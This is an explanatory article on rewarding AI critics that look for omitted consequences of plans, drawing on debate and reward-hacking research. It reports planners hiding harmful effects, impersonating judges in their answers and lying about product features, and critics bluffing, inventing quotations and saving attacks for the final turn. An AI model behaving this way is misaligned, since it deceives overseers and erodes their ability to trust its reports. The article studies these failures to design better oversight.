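# Reward design for critics that look for omitted consequences of plans

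## The plan, the critic and the judge

In research on AI oversight, a critic is a model whose task is to find errors and omissions in someone else's work. Critics can review plans. A planner, which may be an AI system or a person, proposes a course of action. The critic looks for harmful effects that the planner has not disclosed, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the plan and the critique and decides whether the plan goes ahead. An omitted consequence is an undisclosed effect that matters to the judge. Critics usually learn through rewards, so the choice of what to reward matters a lot. If every alarm earns a reward, the critic has a reason to invent some, and if the penalty for mistakes is too large, it may not report a danger it has found.

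### Why a planner leaves things out

Without a critic, a judge reads the description of a plan and scores it, and the score trains the planner. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Nothing in this process measures the plan's real effects, so the planner can raise its score by improving either the plan or its description. Omitting a bad effect from the description is often easier than improving the plan.

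Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down once somebody optimises hard for it. The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where an answer key exists. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising, which is all a developer without the answer key would have seen, but the share of correct answers fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate.

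Advising customers is closer to planning than maths is. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of a conversation, before anyone knew how the purchase turned out. Only the assistants could see each product's features. Satisfaction rose steadily through training, while the real value of the purchases fell until it was negative. The researchers computed that value from the product's price and whether it met the customer's need. The assistants had learned to exaggerate good features and to omit or play down bad ones.

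*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, examined how this kind of training affects a model's knowledge. When an assistant had information that a product lacked a feature, the training raised the rate at which it falsely claimed the feature from 11.8% to 67.9%. It also increased what the paper calls paltering, which is misleading with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks. The researchers' probes suggested that the model still represented the truth about as well as before but had mostly stopped reporting it. These were small models, so the rates are probably a poor guide to a current system. But the incentive does not depend on a model's size, and if the model still has the knowledge, a second copy with a different reward might report it.

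### What a critic adds

A critic can be useful because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer code, where checking a reported bug takes less work than discovering one. The paper tested the idea on summaries of short texts. People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they could also read critiques written by a model. In some summaries the writer had hidden a flaw on purpose, and readers found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. The help did not make readers noticeably more gullible. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' own critiques valid, compared with 73% for readers without help. Most of the model's critiques pointed to something the summary should have covered, so much of the help was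 with omissions. However, the readers could check each summary against the original text, and people reviewing a plan have no such text.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) strongly influenced the proposal to have one AI system look for flaws in another's answers. Irving and his colleagues worried that an answer could have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. In their example, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, answer the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The human judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali.

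Alice's objection points out an omitted consequence of Bob's proposal, which is that the traveller would have no passport on the day of the flight. The traveller would care about this a good deal, had not thought of it, and can check it quickly once Alice brings it up. Bob then replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If that is soon enough, Alice's objection fails, because the trip would not have the consequence she claimed. So a judge who stops listening after the first plausible objection can be just as wrong as one who never heard it. The 2018 design lets the exchange run until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

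In that game, one good objection is enough to win. The agents do not list everything relevant to the holiday, which Irving and colleagues consider a strength because it keeps debates short. This suits a choice between Alaska and Bali. But an organisation about to act on a plan usually wants to hear about every serious effect first, and a critic that stops at its first winning objection will not report them all.

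Later experiments give the two agents different jobs. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the planner (which they call the generator, or Alice) receives the task, reasons in private and writes an answer. The critic (Bob) receives the task and the answer, but not the private reasoning, and writes objections. The judge receives the task, the answer and the objections, and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. One model plays both planner and critic under different instructions, while the judge is a weaker model that does not learn. The planner's reward is the share of votes that the answer is correct, and the critic's is the remaining share, so six such votes out of eight give the planner 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In these maths experiments, the judge stayed reliable for longer with this zero-sum reward than with no critic.

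In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use the same three roles, but call the planner the "proposer" and let the critic agree with the answer if it finds nothing wrong. Their results on code and logic puzzles suggest that a critic helps only if it can tell good answers from bad better than the judge can, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

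The arrangement has limits however the roles are assigned. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, an essay defending zero-sum rewards, concedes that some flaws are too hard for the critic to find and others are too hard for the judge to confirm even after the critic points them out. Some things also look like flaws but are not, which gives the critic an unfair advantage.

### A hospital moves its records

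An invented case makes the different kinds of objection easier to keep apart. A hospital will move its pharmacy records to a new supplier over one weekend. The description that reaches the hospital's board covers the schedule and the cost and has nothing on side effects. A critic could file any of four objections:

- Allergy warnings will be off for 36 hours. This is real and serious. For a day and a half, no alert will appear when someone is about to give a patient a drug that the patient is allergic to.
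- Staff will have to reset their passwords. This is real and trivial.
- The gap in allergy warnings will kill dozens of patients. This one is inflated: the gap is real, but the critic has overstated how much harm it will do.
- The supplier may sell patient records. This is fabricated. In the example the supplier would do no such thing, though the word "may" makes the claim awkward to disprove.

Two measures describe how well a critic has done. Precision is the share of its objections that are real, and recall is the share of the real omissions that it reported:

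precision = real objections filed ÷ all objections filed

recall = real omissions reported ÷ all real omissions

Suppose the warning gap and the passwords are the only real effects the description omits. Suppose also that an objection counts as real only if it is true as stated, so the inflated objection fails.

| What the critic files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Warning gap only | 1/1 | 1/2 |
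| Passwords only | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| Warning gap and sale of records | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four objections | 2/4 | 2/2 |

The first two critics get identical scores, although one told the board something that could save a life and the other told it about passwords. The reward therefore needs to give some weight to severity as well as to the number of objections. That makes the rule about inflation more important. A lenient checker that accepts any objection with some truth in it would pass the claim about dozens of deaths and raise the last critic's precision to 3/4. If severity also counted towards the reward, the critic would then get a higher reward for exaggerating the gap than for describing it accurately.

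Precision and recall tend to trade off. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on models that review computer code, reports that longer critiques cover more of the serious problems, a measure much like recall, but also contain more invented bugs and nitpicks. Computing precision requires checking each of the critic's objections, while computing recall requires a full list of the real omissions, which a board that needs a critic does not have. If the move had a third effect that nobody reported, the last critic's recall would be 2/3 instead of 1, but its four objections would not show this. Researchers get round this with planted omissions, removing a known effect from a description and checking whether the critic reports it.

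A test that scores only the board's decision can reward a critic for a fabrication. Suppose the board postpones the move because the critic has falsely claimed that records will be sold. Postponing may well be right because of the warning gap, so the critic would get full marks. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), most experiments on oversight have been tests of this kind, and researchers have given far less attention to whether judges who reject flawed work have identified the true problem.

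### Why an omission is harder to judge than an error

If the planner had written that allergy warnings would stay on all weekend, a board member could ask the pharmacy whether that was true. If the planner doesn't mention the warnings, the board member has no claim to check, and every sentence in the description can still be accurate.

AI judges are much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models score notes of medical consultations against the transcripts, and compared the scores for flawed and intact versions of the same note. When the researchers had added or altered something, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the design of the judge. When the researchers had removed a fact, the judges did so in 50–63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Chen, Chen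 and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers and found that models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. They explain that a model can check a wrong entry directly, but has to redo the work of writing the list to find a missing one.

The judge's instructions also matter. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78–99% of worked solutions that lacked a required step. They were asked whether the answer followed, so it was defensible to pass a solution if a reader could fill in the gap. A board that asks whether a plan looks sound could similarly justify approving an incomplete description, since it has not asked whether the description is complete.

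Evidence is mixed on whether human readers miss omissions more often than other errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI system's reasoning about a moral question. Readers flagged an error in 39% of the cases with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with a fabricated detail; they also flagged 15.5% of the cases with no error. Omissions barely lowered agreement with the system's verdict, which averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 for clean reasoning and 3.4 for reasoning with a fabrication. Of the three errors, an omission would lose the least approval for a planner rewarded on approval. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. The difference may be that physicians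 know what such a message should contain, while the public has no similar checklist for moral reasoning.

Turning an omission into something explicit seems to make it easier to spot. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The models did far worse than at spotting inserted lines, but improved by about 36% on average when a marker stood in each gap. Nobody can mark the gaps in the medical notes in advance, so Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The better of their two versions flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the intact ones, which is better than guessing but still missed most of the notes with omissions. A critic's objection similarly puts the omitted consequence into a statement the board can check, such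 as "Allergy warnings will be off for 36 hours."

All these tests had a source to check against, such as a transcript, an original document or a known list. A plan's effects have no such source because they have not happened yet. The critic has to predict them from what it knows about pharmacies and suppliers, and the judge has to check that prediction. A phone call to the supplier might be enough to check what the critic said about the passwords, and perhaps about the 36 hours, but it can't establish whether dozens of patients would die or what the supplier might do with the records in three years' time. So the judge can easily confirm a flaw once the critic names it, but mostly in cases where the critic was honest to begin with.

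## Paying the critic when the plan is rejected

The simplest reward for a critic is the zero-sum one described earlier, in which the planner receives r, the share of the judge's votes that accept the plan, and the critic receives 1 − r. Irving and colleagues used rewards of this kind in their 2018 proposal to train two agents against each other. The two rewards add up to one rather than zero, but as Kenton and colleagues note, this makes no difference to how the two sides should play. Subtracting a half from each reward would make the sum zero without changing either side's best moves.

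The critic's objections affect its reward only through the judge's votes. Nobody has to establish whether a particular objection is true, so the rule works even for plans whose effects nobody can check yet. But the critic gets the same reward for a false objection as for a true one if it changes as many votes.

### What the critic would earn at the hospital

Suppose the judge votes eight times on the hospital's plan to move its pharmacy records. Suppose too that there is a repaired version of the plan, in which the old system goes on showing allergy warnings all weekend and the description mentions the password resets. The repaired plan is sound. The vote counts here are only an illustration:

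| Plan | What the critic files | Votes to accept | Planner's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Original | Warning gap | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Original | Warning gap and sale of records | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Repaired | A statement that the plan is sound | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Repaired | Sale of records | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

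The rule rewards the critic for reporting real omissions, since reporting the warning gap triples its reward. But adding the false claim about the sale of records raises the reward slightly further. On the repaired plan, the honest critic gets no reward and the dishonest one gets 0.375.

More generally, the critic's reward is the share of votes against the plan, so it gains from a fabricated objection whenever the objection raises that share. It never gains by conceding that a plan is sound, because a concession won't turn a vote against the plan. (The exception would be a judge who trusts the critic so little that praise counts as a warning.)

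A judge who sometimes catches lies helps, but mostly on flawed plans. Suppose that a critic caught lying about the sale of records loses all credibility, so that the board ignores the warning gap too and the critic's reward falls back to 0.25. If c is the chance of getting caught, adding the lie to the true objection pays only when

0.875 × (1 − c) + 0.25 × c > 0.75,

which means when c is below one in five. On the repaired plan the critic has no true objection to put at risk. It earns zero if it concedes and zero if the judge catches the lie, so lying pays unless the judge is certain to catch it. The incentive to fabricate is therefore hardest to remove when the plan is sound.

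As in the holiday debate, the rule also gives the critic no reason to go on once its first objection has turned every vote.

### The case for opposed interests

The main argument for rewarding the critic when a plan is rejected is that gentler schemes give it a reason to withhold objections. The 2020 essay in defence of zero-sum rewards, which the previous section drew on, proposes keeping the planner's and critic's rewards opposed and handling false alarms by letting the planner reply.

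The essay's central example is a critic that has noticed a fatal flaw which is hard to explain. Raising it would increase the critic's chance of winning by 5%, but would carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. One way to fill in the numbers is to suppose that the critic wins half the time if it keeps quiet, and 55% of the time if it raises the flaw and the judge can follow. If a confused judge means a draw, worth half a win, the critic can expect

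0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545

from raising the flaw, which is better than the 0.5 it gets from silence. Now suppose the designers want clearer arguments and decide that both sides lose if the judge ends up confused. Raising the flaw is then worth

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495,

and the critic does better to say nothing about a fatal flaw.

A joint penalty for confusion gives the planner and the critic a shared interest to protect, and so does a joint bonus for good work. At the hospital, for example, the warning gap might come from an obscure mismatch between two databases, and a critic that shared the planner's penalty might leave the mismatch unexplained to avoid the risk of confusion. According to the essay, a joint penalty would probably still improve ordinary discussions between people.

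Opposed rewards don't guarantee opposed behaviour if the two sides hold different beliefs. If one person thinks a sweet is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, they will both want the first person to eat it. Using two copies of one model, as Kenton and colleagues do, should prevent most such cases.

Economists have a different argument for paying partisans, based on effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an explanation for why courts and governments so often use people who each argue one side instead of a single neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises the reasoning. A contract about a decision is easier to write than one about the quality of the evidence behind it, so the employer has to pay according to the decision. But evidence for and against a proposal cancels out, so an investigator who has found both leaves the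 decision unchanged, just like one who has found nothing.

To see how this works, suppose the hospital board can make the move, cancel it or run a trial on one ward. It will choose the trial unless the evidence points one way. A neutral investigator earns a fee F if the board chooses something other than the trial. Looking for evidence on one side costs K and succeeds 60% of the time. The investigator's expected profit is

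- one side only: 0.6F − K
- both sides: 0.48F − 2K

The chance of finding evidence on exactly one side is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The second search doubles the cost and makes the fee less likely, so no fee is large enough to make it worthwhile. With two partisans, the board pays each one only if the decision goes that partisan's way. If both search, each is paid with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a partisan who doesn't search has no chance of being paid. A fee of K ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2K, therefore covers each partisan's search cost, and the board gets both searches.

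This is a good reason to expect that a critic with a stake in rejection will look hard for problems, but not a reason to believe what it reports. In the model that Beniers and colleagues adopt and extend, agents cannot forge or conceal information, but an AI critic can do both. The argument also assumes that the employer cannot pay for evidence directly. If the board could recognise genuine evidence and pay K ÷ 0.6 for each piece, a single investigator would have reason to search for evidence on both sides, and partisans would have no advantage. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of research, finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, and also studies contracts that depend on the information an agent provides.

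### Training a planner against a critic

Kenton and colleagues provide the most detailed test of the zero-sum rule. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class serves as both planner and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the frozen judge. On its own, the judge solves about two thirds of the problems, which resemble those in a difficult American school competition. The planner starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The researchers use the correct answers only to measure results.

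The planner's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and 74.7% with the critic. Training directly on the correct answers, which is impossible for tasks that need a judge, gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and training on the answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three training runs without a critic and four with one, and only one run used the correct answers.

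Two percentage points is a small difference. The researchers care more that accuracy held up after its peak, whereas it fell with the judge alone. This matters to them because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, the planner learned to insert comments in its answers that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the planner did not learn these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

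The critic's development was less encouraging. It learned to point out steps that the planner had skipped or failed to justify, as intended, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but each vote was worth an eighth of the reward, so swaying even one vote earned the critic something.

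Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did. This happened even though the default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to put truth first and confirm correct solutions. Critics told instead to give the strongest possible evidence against the answer behaved the same way after training. A developer who rewards a critic for rejections therefore can't rely on instructions to keep it honest.

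In one published exchange, the planner computed a minimum at a boundary value that no permitted numbers can reach. The critic identified this in a few sentences, and the judge checked the point and agreed. In another, the planner's solution was correct, but the critic claimed that it contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim. The judge could do this because the whole argument was written out, unlike the effects of a plan.

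Kenton and colleagues also tried versions that allowed draws and versions with a frozen critic, which didn't learn alongside the planner. In preliminary runs, neither did better than having no critic, and both sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic has to train with the planner. The result for draws is weak evidence against using them to let the critic concede honestly, because the runs were preliminary and draws could fail for reasons unrelated to honesty.

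### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It could then no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on what the two sides told it. This is closer to the position of someone judging a plan, who usually can't work out the consequences independently.

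The critic responded by bluffing. It routinely made up quotations from the planner's answer or falsely claimed that the planner had misread the question, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, but its verdicts and the planner's answers stayed more accurate than they did without a critic.

When the planner could rebut the critique, the weakened judge looked at the mathematical details again, and the planner's accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The tone did not improve, as the critic kept bluffing and the planner answered with capitals and accusations of its own. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no benefit, apparently because that judge was already managing without one.

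A made-up quotation is about the easiest lie to expose, because the planner can point to the original text. If a critic misquoted the schedule in the hospital plan, a right of reply would let the planner correct it quickly. A right of reply would help much less against the claim that the supplier may sell records, because the planner can only deny it.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and don't regard it as a failure of the method. In their commentary on the paper, they explain that after training they keep only the planner's first answer. The critic's role is to put pressure on the planner, and they compare it to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, the method can be working correctly even if the critic lies. They concede that the trained critic, which demanded that the judge recognise a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", fell short of a good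 lawyer and appeared to be exploiting the judge. In early runs with no limit on critique length, it exploited the judge until the planner's accuracy collapsed.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

A team in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, ran a similar experiment in 2026 and saw the planner and the critic move in opposite directions. Both were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. The tasks were the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The team compared two forms of debate against two baselines, one in which the planner faced the judge alone and one that trained on the correct answers. In the shorter debate, the critic replied once to the planner's proposal. The longer debate added an answer from the planner and a final reply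 from the critic.

With the weak judge, the planner's accuracy rose in both forms of debate and ended up between the accuracies of the two comparison runs, as the team had hoped. With the stronger judge, all four methods performed about the same, probably because that judge could classify almost every answer correctly from the start.

In the longer debates with the weak judge, agreement between the verdict and the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The same thing happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely. The researchers found in the transcripts that the critic had learned to attack every proposal in harsh and emotive language, insisting for example that a correct answer failed to meet the standard of a complete proof. In the longer debates, it had also learned to say at first that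 the proposal appeared correct, and then declare it wrong in its final turn, when the planner could no longer respond.

The researchers ran each method once, with one random seed, and put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the planner-only comparison. They describe the results only as signs of life. Kenton and colleagues also object that the model already did so well on MATH that the researchers had to limit the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues think their own harder problems give a more realistic picture, which could explain why their normal judge stayed reliable for longer. But their critic also began bluffing when the judge was weakened, so both experiments suggest that the zero-sum rule produces false objections when the judge is easy to fool.

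A planner can improve even while the judge is rejecting its correct answers, because training only compares rewards for answers to the same question. For each question, the MATS team ran eight debates and subtracted the planner's average reward from each of its eight rewards. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A critic can therefore lower all the rewards without changing the direction of learning.

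An illustration with four right and four wrong answers to one question:

| | Acceptance rate, right answers | Acceptance rate, wrong answers | Average | Reward relative to average, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic turns harsh | 90% | 30% | 60% | +0.30 / −0.30 |
| After | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | +0.075 / −0.075 |

In the second row, the judge rejects four out of five correct answers. The planner still has an incentive to be correct, because the judge rejects wrong answers even more often. That incentive is a quarter of its former size, which makes learning slower and noisier. It would disappear only if the critic became equally persuasive against right and wrong answers, and it would reverse if false objections to right answers persuaded the judge more often than true objections to wrong ones.

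The MATS team blames the critic's behaviour on the fact that it always gains from a rejection, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily whenever the planner can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides give their closing statements simultaneously so that neither can save an attack for the end. They don't know whether such changes would make the game sound or just lead to a series of new tricks.

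Simultaneous statements look like the safer change, since they keep the rewards opposed. The penalty could lead the critic to withhold true objections that are hard to explain, because a judge who can't follow them may well side with a planner who calls them spurious. Giving the penalty to the planner as a bonus would keep the game zero-sum, but it wouldn't remove that risk, and it would give the planner a reason to call every objection spurious.

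### Does the critic have to be trained to win?

If training teaches the critic to bluff, one alternative is to leave it untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, tested something close to this in 2026. In place of training, they used best-of-n, which takes less compute: a model makes n attempts, and the one that scores highest is kept. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score, much as longer training would, and the researchers can set n separately for the planner and the critic.

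For each question they collected 50 proposed solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then scored every combination by estimating the probability that the planner was right. They put pressure on the critic by favouring the critiques that lowered the score most, and on the planner by favouring the solutions that still scored well after those critiques. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both sides and covered 28 questions from programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

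On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect and also helped on the proofs. But choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to the planner's accuracy. A rebuttal round helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Selecting the best rebuttals also added essentially nothing.

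Most of the benefit came from having a critic at all, and little or none from making it better at winning. If that held for real training, a developer could use a critic that had only been given instructions, and avoid rewarding it for deception. Kenton and colleagues' failed runs with frozen critics are evidence against this. The results may differ because best-of-n picks among answers the model would have given anyway, while thousands of training steps give the planner time to learn what a particular frozen critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over from one question to the next, and its results were too noisy to rule out small benefits from a stronger critic. Because the models ran with reasoning switched off to save money, critics often announced several imaginary flaws before a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt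 them.

### When somebody has to act on the objections

All these experiments measure success mainly by the planner's answers. This makes sense for developers training a planner, because they will discard the critic afterwards, a wrongly rejected answer only weakens the training signal, and they can average over thousands of questions. If the hospital's planner had trained against a hostile critic on many earlier plans, it might have learned to keep the allergy warnings running, or at least to mention that they would be off, because a critic would otherwise have used the gap to argue against its plan. Nobody has yet shown this for plans. In the maths experiments, the planner's reward depends on the final answer, and none of them measured whether planners disclose more.

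The hospital's board, by contrast, has one plan and a list of objections, and must decide what to do based on that list. If the critic behaves as it did with the weakened judge, some of the objections will be made up, and the board will not know which. If the board rejects a sound plan, the hospital loses whatever the plan would have achieved. Even a correct rejection gives the board little information about what to fix. After a few false alarms, the board may stop reading the critic's reports, including the one about allergy warnings.

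The comparisons that protect the planner's training don't help here either. In the illustration above, the judge was still four times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, and the planner could learn from that difference. But a board that followed the same judge's verdicts would reject 80% of sound plans.

Kenton and colleagues do suggest that developers could occasionally run the full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. They suggest this would work best with models already trained for debate. But such a critic would have learned in training that concessions earn nothing. It might be very good at finding the gap in the allergy warnings, but the board would still have to check every objection it filed.

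## Paying for each confirmed consequence

Under absolute pay, the critic gains an amount b for each claim the judge confirms and loses an amount c for each one the judge rejects, whatever happens to the plan. If the hospital's board agrees that allergy warnings will be off for 36 hours but goes ahead with the move anyway, the critic still earns b. The critic earns nothing extra for turning more votes against the plan, and it has a reason to continue after its first good objection because each further confirmed claim earns another b. The drawback is that somebody has to decide whether each claim is true, which zero-sum pay does not require.

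### When a claim is worth filing

Suppose the critic expects the judge to confirm a claim with probability q. Silence earns nothing, so the critic does better to file when

qb − (1 − q)c > 0, or equivalently q > c/(b + c).

With b and c both at 10, the critic files any claim with a better than even chance of confirmation. A charge of 2.5 lowers the threshold to one in five, and a charge of 20 raises it to two in three. With no charge, every claim is worth filing, including invented ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* that adjusting the reward this way gave them fine control over how a maths critic behaved after training.

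Judges make mistakes, so a true claim may fail and a false one may succeed. Let t be the chance that the judge confirms a true claim and f the chance that the judge confirms a false one. Finding a true claim also costs the critic some effort, e, while making one up is free. A workable charge has to meet two conditions:

- Fabrication loses money: fb − (1 − f)c < 0, so c > fb/(1 − f).
- Finding and filing a true claim makes money: tb − (1 − t)c − e > 0, so c < (tb − e)/(1 − t).

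With b = 10, f = 0.2, t = 0.7 and e = 1, the charge must be between 2.5 and 20. At a charge of 5, for example, the critic loses an average of 2 on a fabrication and gains an average of 4.5 on a true claim, after subtracting e for the effort of finding it.

Where the charge falls within this wide range matters when the critic is unsure whether a claim is true. If the critic gives a claim probability p of being true, the judge will confirm it with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. At a charge of 5, the critic files any claim it considers more than 27% likely. At 10 it needs to be 60% sure, and at 20 it needs to be 93% sure. A board worried about patients' lives would probably want a charge near the bottom of the range and accept some false alarms.

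If the judge confirms false claims 70% of the time, just as often as true ones, the lower limit rises to 23.3 while the upper limit stays at 20, so no charge works. Raising the reward to 100 doesn't help, because the lower limit becomes 233 and the upper limit 230. The judge's verdict no longer indicates whether a claim is true, and the honest critic differs from the dishonest one only in having spent resources on a search.

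Economists have studied the same problem in schemes that pay whistleblowers. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) model an employee who may report a firm, a court that may wrongly convict or acquit it, and a sanction for employees caught making false reports. They find that larger rewards need tougher sanctions. When the firm can retaliate, nobody reports if the reward is below a certain minimum, whatever the ratio of reward to sanction. The effort of searching likewise sets a minimum reward for a critic. If the charge is always half the reward, a true claim in the hospital example is worth finding only when b is above about 1.8.

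In their model, a court can fail by being too strict or too lenient. If its standard of proof is too high, employees never report, and if it is too low, they report whether or not the firm is guilty. The firm always breaks the law in both cases, since its conduct makes no difference to whether it gets reported. The equivalent for a critic, with b = 10, c = 5 and e = 1, might look like this:

| Judge | Confirms false claims | Confirms true claims | Average gain from fabricating | Average gain from finding a true claim |
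|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 30% | −4.25 | −1.5 |
| Moderate | 20% | 70% | −2 | 4.5 |
| Lenient | 60% | 90% | 4 | 7.5 |

The same charge stops the critic from making claims under the strict judge and makes lying profitable under the lenient one. A developer therefore has to measure how strict the judge is before setting the charge, and again if the judge changes. Buccirossi and colleagues also expect courts to become stricter with witnesses who stand to gain from a conviction, and a judge who knows that the critic is paid for confirmed claims might react similarly. The only policy they find helpful without reservation is making the court more accurate. They add that American whistleblower programmes, some of which pay 10–30% of the resulting fines, have not had a major problem with false reports. But American courts can punish perjury and can usually examine documents about past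 events.

### Severity and exaggeration

A flat reward gives a critic as much for finding that a plan would force password resets as for finding that it would leave a gap in allergy warnings. Since trivial effects are usually easier to find, the critic would spend its time on those.

Rewarding the critic according to the severity it claims would be worse. Suppose the hospital measures severity in points, and the warning gap is worth 10. An accurate claim has a 70% chance of confirmation. An exaggerated version, with dozens of deaths, claims 100 points and has a 30% chance. If the critic earns the points it claims, it averages 7 points for the accurate claim and 30 for the exaggerated one. No fixed penalty for unconfirmed claims corrects this, because the penalty would have to be above 57.5 points to make accuracy the better choice, but above 23.3 the accurate claim loses points on average.

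A penalty that grows with the number of points claimed works better. If the critic loses as many points as it claimed whenever the judge rejects the claim, the accurate version earns 4 points on average and the exaggerated one loses 40. Mild exaggeration may still raise the critic's score. If the critic claims 15 points and the chance of confirmation falls only to 65%, it earns 4.5 on average.

The judge could instead decide how severe the confirmed harm is and base the reward on that, regardless of the critic's estimate. Technology companies do something similar with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) studied Google's programme after July 2024, when the company raised its rewards by up to 200% for bugs in the highest-impact tier. Google then received more high-value bugs. This suggests that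 paying for severity can shift effort towards serious problems, at least where the company can reproduce the flaw on its own systems.

The judge who assesses severity can still be swayed. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), an analysis of 9,942 published bug reports from 316 programmes, found that nearly identical reports could receive different verdicts, and that reporters with better reputations got slightly more favourable ones. A critic with a good record might therefore find it easier to get an exaggerated severity accepted. Hiding the critic's identity and its proposed severity from the judge would remove some of this influence, but the critic could still exaggerate in how it words the claim.

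The likelihood of a harm can be overstated too. A scoring rule deals with this by asking the critic for a probability and paying according to how close it was. Under the quadratic rule, a critic that gives probability r loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If the critic's real belief is q, its expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (q − r)²,

which is smallest when r equals q. A critic that thinks there is a 10% chance of an injured patient expects to lose 0.09 if it reports 10%, and 0.34 if it reports 60%.

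A critic could score well under this rule by making dull predictions, such as a zero chance that the hospital roof will collapse. The developer can prevent this by recording the board's estimate first and rewarding the critic for improving on it. On average, the improvement is the square of the gap between the critic's belief and the board's estimate. If the board assumed a 5% chance that the warnings would go off and the critic believes it is 95%, the expected improvement is 0.81, while for the roof it is about zero. Multiplying the improvement by the harm's judged severity would direct the critic towards serious, unexpected harms.

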